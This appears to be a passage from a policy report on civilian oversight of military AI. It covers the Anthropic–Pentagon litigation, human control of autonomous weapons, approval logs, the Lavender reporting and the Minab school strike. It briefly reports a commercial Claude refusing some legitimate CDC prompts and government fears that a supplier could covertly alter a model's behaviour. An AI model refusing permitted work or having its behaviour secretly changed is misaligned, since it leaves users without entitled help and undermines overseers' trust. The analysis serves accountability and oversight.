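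Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In March, Rita Lin, a judge in California, blocked the measures before her. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. The two courts later reached opposite results.

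| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one, because motive does not matter |
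| Free speech | The government punished the company for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | The company should have had a hearing first | A later hearing was enough |

The difference between the laws explains much of this. The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin relied partly on public posts in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance.

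Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly change a model before delivering it.

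The D.C. Circuit accepted a version of this concern. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered it manipulation to train a model to follow restrictions. In California, by contrast, undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon existed only in the contract and that the company had no technical means to enforce them.

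Built-in restrictions can obstruct a government's work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon's tests might also miss a change that affects only rare situations. But if every supplier's model carries this risk, excluding one supplier does little to reduce it. A minister worried about hidden changes should test every supplier's models more thoroughly.

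On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse predicts that the court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

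The label under the 2018 law remained in force, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The California court rejected the much wider ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

The dispute illustrates the competence–control trade-off. The Pentagon imposed a binding contract term and penalised a company that refused it, but gave up a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". By April other parts of the government were discussing with Anthropic how to use its newer model, Mythos, for cybersecurity.

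### Whether a supplier may limit military use

Neither ruling depended on whether companies should restrict what elected governments do with their products. Hegseth thinks they should not, and he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute argues more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

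This argument is most convincing when applied to the alleged real-time calls. A commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation gives part of the decision to someone voters cannot remove. If civilians have a right to be wrong, they also have a right to use AI that its makers consider unreliable, provided the use is lawful.

A company is not in the chain of command, so it can normally refuse to sell, whereas an officer must obey a lawful order even if he dislikes it. Anthropic's limits bound the Pentagon only because it had accepted them, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. According to both Lin's judgment and Thayer's statement, the two sides could end their relationship.

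A company has little freedom to refuse if refusing brings a severe penalty. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. But a supplier's refusal has more effect when it has few competitors. If the only three companies with a good enough model all refused the same use, they would in practice have decided national policy. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, so Anthropic was not in that position.

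Anthropic's limits can also be seen as a response to gaps in the law. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and the executive branch is usually the first to decide what the law permits. Where Congress has not addressed a new kind of surveillance, a supplier's contract may contain the only specific limit on it.

Senator Elissa Slotkin compared AI with the wartime project to build the atomic bomb and said she did not believe that a private company "should get to decide what the rules are", according to Navy Times. She also said that it was Congress's role to provide "left and right limits", so she does not conclude that the executive should be left to set its own rules.

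Her view is persuasive because limits set by companies are a weak form of oversight. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in negotiations, and could have given up the rest. The Pentagon can switch to a supplier that has none. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot tell whether the military follows its limits. A law would apply to every supplier, and inspectors could check compliance. But the bills before Congress have not passed, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. Until Congress acts, removing a supplier's limits may leave no specific limits in their place.

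Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits, and an overseer should treat them differently. It said the limits reflected its knowledge of how its models fail, and that dropping them would contradict the company's values. An overseer can check the first claim by asking for the test results, which she should want to see even if she thinks the company should have no veto. The second reason gives her no evidence about the model, and voters need not share the company's values.

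The dispute could discourage suppliers from giving such warnings. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were supporting Anthropic's petition, but the concern applies to other suppliers. In his memo, Michael cited an executive's question about an operation as a reason to distrust the company. Suppliers' engineers are among the few people outside the military who could recognise when the military is using a model for a task it does badly. The Pentagon has good reason to stop them discussing secret operations with outsiders, but it could let those with clearances report faults directly to its inspector general.

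## Supervising autonomous weapons in use and investigating harm

When the armed forces use an AI system in a war, both operators and legislators supervise its use. An operator watches a weapon, or a screen of recommended targets, and has seconds or minutes to stop a mistaken attack. Legislators supervise the military, usually months after the attack. They can still find out whether the operator had a real chance to stop it and, if not, change the orders, the staffing or the law.

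Suppose one operator supervises eight of the drones that hunt missile launchers, and each drone warns him ten seconds before it fires. If each finds a target every ten minutes on average, at random times, about one warning in five will overlap with a warning from another drone, and he will have to neglect one of them. The air force could still truthfully tell a committee that a human supervises every attack. To discover the problem, the committee would need the operator's testimony or a record of when each warning appeared and how he responded.

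### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments want international law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. Under this standard, people must understand what a weapon will do, be able to direct or stop it, and answer for the result. An operator doesn't understand a drone well enough if he doesn't know that it mistakes some lorries for launchers. If he knows this but loses his radio link, he can't direct or stop the drone. If nobody recorded who activated it, an investigator may be unable to establish who should answer for the result.

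The standard does not always require a person to approve each target. A crew that sends a drone to search an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may know fairly well what it will hit, and much better than an officer who approves a different building every two minutes.

Some governments think existing law is enough. The United States told a UN expert group in 2020 that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to autonomous weapons. If using an autonomous weapon led to fewer violations of that law than using soldiers, requiring human control as well could keep the weapon out of use and lead to more civilian deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that commanders find it hard to obey the law with weapons whose effects they cannot predict or limit, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). This objection is to unpredictable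 weapons, so it is weaker if tests show that a weapon behaves predictably in the place where a commander wants to use it.

Another criticism is that the standard directs attention to the last person in the process. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told members of Congress in September 2026 that the debate should not focus only on how autonomous a system is. At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm to accept, and the machine works within that limit, Military Times reports. Even an operator with full control of the drone may have no say over that limit.

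Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, extends the idea of meaningful human control to democratic governance. Applied to a legislature, the standard would require members to understand what the armed forces' systems do, be able to restrict them, and answer to voters for allowing them. This makes the term much broader, almost another name for civilian control. But it covers a case the narrower version misses, in which an operator fully controls a weapon the legislature has never heard of.

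### The November 2026 conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon at the parties' review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings.

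The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Before the conference, the group had agreed on some elements but not on legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered treaty negotiations at once. The month before, 163 states had called for such negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

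States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined either treaty, so a similar agreement on autonomous weapons might not bind the countries most likely to use them. In the meantime, the existing law of armed conflict applies, and any legislature can set stricter limits for its own forces.

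### What a recorded approval proves

In the spring of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that American law makes commanders responsible for such decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. A committee that wants to test Hegseth's claim will probably receive a record that an officer approved each target. But Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

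Suppose targeting software sends one officer 30 recommendations an hour. If he works without a break, he has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, as the minister's rule assumes, he can do only three an hour. If he checks two properly, he has about 43 seconds for each of the other 28.

In an eight-hour shift he receives 240 recommendations. Suppose 12 of them (5 per cent) are wrong. Suppose also that he catches a quarter of the wrong ones with a two-minute look and 80 per cent with a 20-minute check, and approves 98 per cent of the correct ones either way.

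| | Two minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Officers needed for 30 recommendations an hour | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations approved, out of 12 | 9 | 2 or 3 |
| Chance that an approved target is wrong | 3.9% | 1.1% |

The chance of error was 5 per cent before anyone looked, and a quick approval barely changes that. But a record that contains only a name, a target and the word "approved" is the same in both columns.

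If an officer approves everything, the software may be excellent or he may not be checking. The minister could find out by having inspectors add known errors to the officer's queue and block anyone from acting on them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens. If the officer stops 10 of 40 planted errors, his true catch rate is probably between 13 and 41 per cent, and even 41 per cent is too low. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the officer must not be able to tell that they were planted.

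### Experiments on automated advice

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. The opposite, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft, then some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also varied the description of the adviser and measured participants' knowledge and experience of AI.

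People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and participants' self-confidence also affected whether they switched answers.

The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for an answer. Trained officers might do better, or pressure might make them do worse. The study also compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it does not show the effect of training. Still, it gives the minister reason to test officers after a short course on AI instead of assuming the course made them more careful. Chapa recommended specialised training for people who work with targeting systems, and planted errors would be a way to measure its effect.

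### The reporting on Lavender

The best-known allegation of mass approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. His account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

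If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and the check would have removed only the women among them. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts of the software are partly compatible, since a database that combines sources can also produce scores or a ranking, but they conflict directly about what the analysts did. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is substantial evidence, but readers cannot check who they are or how typical their units were. An Israeli overseer with access to the system's records could settle much of the dispute by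 checking how long analysts kept each file open and which other sources they consulted.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, describes two obstacles that such an overseer would face. National security agencies work in secret, so outsiders cannot see what they do. AI software is often opaque, so even the officials who use it may be unable to explain its output.

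Secrecy and opaque software each block the usual remedy for the other. Independent engineers could examine the software, but secrecy keeps them out. Legislators with clearances can demand reasons from officials, but the officials may know only that the software gave a target a high score. A committee could therefore question everyone involved and still not learn why they attacked a particular house.

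Deeks wants Congress to set rules, modeled on the covert action law, for high-risk uses of AI in national security. Senior officials would have to approve such uses and inform Congress. She also looks for help from inside the executive, including its lawyers and inspectors, and from outsiders with some influence over it, such as technology companies and allied governments.

Her main remedy, notice to Congress, is better suited to secrecy than to opaque software. From a notice like the 72-hour one proposed for autonomous cyber weapons, legislators would learn that a system exists, but they would still need engineers who can test it. If the president told only the Gang of Eight, those legislators might have no technical staff to help them. Companies are a doubtful check too, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Allies could be more useful during a joint campaign, since they risk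 sharing the blame for a bad strike and so have a reason to ask how the target was chosen.

### Soldiers who refuse and soldiers who talk

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to fully autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law more accurately than people do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not require them to, so they can spare someone they could lawfully kill. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom essential to humanity in war. They argue that autonomous weapons would systematically use force to the full extent that the law allows.

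The September hearing opened with an example from 2004, when an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to fire on the men, who were celebrating their brother's wedding.

A programmer could build in restraint, for example by having a weapon attack only people who are shooting at someone. But that rule would cover only the cases the programmer foresaw, and the squad leader responded to something he had not expected. Unlike machines, some soldiers also kill unlawfully out of anger or fear. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that autonomous weapons may be more precise, so their objection is about the value of the choice itself. A reader who cares only about the number of civilian deaths would want to know whether soldiers show mercy that the law does not require more often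 than they kill unlawfully.

Civilian control also limits a pilot's freedom to refrain from attacking. If a minister lawfully orders an attack, the pilot cannot refuse merely out of mercy. He may refrain when his orders leave the decision to him, as they did in Kirkuk.

Soldiers are also witnesses. In 1968, American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers and reported the killings, but the army covered them up. An inquiry began only after Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress in 1969.

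When fewer people are involved in a crime, it is less likely that one of them will report it. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 soldiers does so is about 87 per cent. For five drone operators, it is about 10 per cent. The independence is unrealistic because soldiers in one unit influence each other, but a smaller group would still be less likely to produce a report. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from whistleblowers and investigative reporters instead of government disclosures.

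On the other hand, machines could leave much better records than infantry. Nobody at My Lai recorded every shot with its time, its position and what the soldier saw. A drone can store all of that, without the forgetting or loyalty to friends that can distort a soldier's testimony. This could help overseers more than a few extra witnesses would. But the armed forces control the recording, so overseers see it only if somebody hands it over, whereas a soldier can decide to talk without the ministry's permission. The drone footage from the Mosul strike that killed Basim Razzo's family was lost to an equipment error, and Congress spent a year trying to get unedited videos of the boat strikes.

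A legislature should therefore make sure that records will be kept and available before it lets machines replace soldiers who could have been witnesses. It can require the armed forces to keep logs for a fixed number of years. It can also give someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, direct access to those logs, and protect the remaining operators and engineers when they report misconduct.

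### What a log must hold

To reconstruct a strike, an outsider needs to know what information people and software had at the time and what each did with it. The table lists the records needed and applies that list to the strike on the school in Minab.

| Record | What an outsider can establish from it | What it would reveal about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, limits and rules of engagement | Whether the attack stayed within what the commander authorised | Whether planners wanted to hit a building or a person |
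| Every input to the software, with its source and date | Whether the information was current | How old the images and the database entry were |
| Software version and settings | Whether engineers can repeat the process | Whether the software could flag old information |
| The software's output, including scores and warnings | What it recommended, and how strongly | How high it ranked the site |
| What each person opened, saw and changed, with times | Whether the checks took place | Whether anyone looked at a recent image |
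| The weapon's sensor data, its route and any attempt to stop it | Why an autonomous weapon attacked a particular object | Probably little, if the missiles flew to fixed coordinates |
| Damage assessments and reports of harm | When the military learned what it had hit | Who knew within hours that the missiles were American |

An engineer who has the inputs, version and settings can run the software again, change one input, such as replacing an old image with a recent one, and see whether the recommendation changes. She can find out what affects the output this way even if she cannot explain how the software works internally. Chapa warned, however, that small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can lead to very different outputs, and that people may be unable to reconstruct a complex system's recommendation afterwards. The engineer should therefore run many variations. Even then, she learns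 how the software would respond, but not whether an officer would have noticed the error without the software.

The armed forces could also alter a log. A simple safeguard is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and send it to the inspector general that evening. Changing even one entry later will produce a different fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents, so sending it poses little risk to secrets. It can't reveal an attack that nobody logged, but inspectors can look for one by comparing the number of logged attacks with the number of missiles missing from the stores.

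Logs are useful only if somebody analyses them. Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting data on whether its thousands of strikes had hit their intended targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI contributed to each incident. This is a modest change to an existing law, but a yes-or-no answer could soon become useless, because the answer will nearly always be yes if nearly every target passes through AI software. Legislators would learn more by comparing the rate of civilian harm for targets the software proposed with the rate for similar targets people proposed, along with the time officers spent on each target.

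### What is known about Minab

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the two Tomahawk missiles that hit an Iranian school were American, according to officials involved in the internal investigation cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door.

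The US State Department said it gave the mission's findings no credibility because the mission reports to the UN Human Rights Council, which the administration considers anti-American. This objects to the source without addressing the evidence. The Pentagon could answer the evidence by publishing its own report.

The outdated database entry is well supported, but published accounts disagree about how planners used it. Bloomberg's sources say the compound entered the target list as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission says the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Both accounts could be true if the commander's supposed presence led planners to give an old target higher priority. A strike aimed at a specific individual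 would have required notice to Congress under section 130f, and committee members can check whether they received it.

The age of the images is also unclear. NDTV relays a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, but the 2018 commercial picture already shows the playground. Perhaps the images were older than reported or too coarse, or nobody recognised what they showed. An investigator could settle this in minutes by looking at the image in the target file.

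### Whether AI contributed

People who ask whether AI was to blame for Minab may mean that it chose the target by itself, that it recommended the target to people, or that people checked less carefully because they trusted the AI. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

No published evidence shows that software chose the school and attacked it without human approval. Cruise missiles don't search for schools to attack, and US Central Command's usual targeting process includes analysts, lawyers and commanders.

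There is more evidence that software helped put the school on the list. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, with the wrong classification, and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Preparing such lists once took staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. But the classification was wrong before Maven received it. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials, speaking to Semafor in March, blamed humans and pointed to the old data.

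Officials involved in the investigation said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts may be accurate, because software can work as its maker promised while its users believe it does more.

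This is plausible evidence of over-reliance, but it comes from unnamed people describing a report that nobody outside the government has seen. It also doesn't show whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Planners working by hand from the same entry might have made the same mistake, but they would have worked more slowly, so they would have struck fewer targets on the first day and someone would have had more time to notice the playground.

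A review by Central Command's civilian-harm team might also have raised doubts about the school, though the officials could not say whether it would have. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. The team had shrunk from ten people to one when Hegseth cut the programme, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some. Such software might have prevented the strike, which supports Feldstein's point that AI can also help verify intelligence. But it may also encourage the same excessive trust unless staff know which errors it misses.

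In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had identified the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). These are the right subjects, but the Pentagon could truthfully answer "yes" to the second question even if an officer had only compared the recommendation with the outdated entry. The members could instead ask which sources the officer consulted, when each was last updated, and how many minutes the check took. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the members should ask what a lawyer checked beyond the draft, since a justification based on the same wrong entry would seem to confirm it.

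### The responsibility gap

The UN mission found that the United States had acted recklessly because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, so the government as a whole had the information. But he did not plan the strike, and the people who planned it or approved the target may never have seen his notes. To convict anyone, a court would need to know what that person knew.

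Autonomous weapons could make this problem worse. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a weapon doing something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander who sent it could not predict this attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical.

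One reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to use the weapon. Suppose the minister approved the missile-hunting drone only for use in desert, and a commander sends it over a town, where it hits a civilian lorry. The commander did not choose the lorry, but he ignored a limit meant to prevent this, so there is no gap in responsibility. His responsibility depends on what he knew about the weapon, which is another reason to keep the results of tests done before it was fielded.

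International law also has a doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a drone has no criminal intent and so commits no crime for which a commander could answer. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whose work Shany and Shereshevsky cite, propose a form of commander liability for autonomous cyber weapons. A commander who learned of two mistaken attacks and kept using the same software would be an obvious candidate for such liability. It would be harder to hold him liable for the first attack if he had no warning of it.

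Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do, whether they use a rifle or a drone, and owes reparation if they break international law, even if no individual is guilty. Magdalena Pacholska argues that this law already covers military AI. Rebecca Crootof suggests a separate system of "war torts", which would make states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons. Holding the state responsible suits Minab, where the knowledge was spread across several offices, but it is hard to enforce. Iranian families have little prospect of making the United States pay, and any payment would come from taxpayers instead of the people who made the decisions. In terms of agency theory, the expected punishment for a careless officer would still be close to zero.

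These replies leave a smaller gap than the one Sparrow described. If a minister accepted a failure rate of one in 1,000 uses, and a properly tested drone used within its limits then hits a lorry by mistake, perhaps no officer has done anything wrong. The same is true of some mistakes by soldiers. A military review of the 2021 Kabul strike, in which people made every decision, found errors but no criminal negligence. But the minister accepted the drone's failure rate in advance and can be asked to defend it.

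A legislature can reduce the remaining gap by requiring a named person to answer for each decision before anyone uses the weapon. The commander would sign for the area and the time, the head of testing for the stated failure rate, and the head of intelligence for the age of the data. Civilians made some of the decisions that officials connect with Minab. The Trump administration demanded the pace of the first day, and Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams. An inquiry that examines only the people who handled the target will miss the civilians who decided how much time and help those people had.
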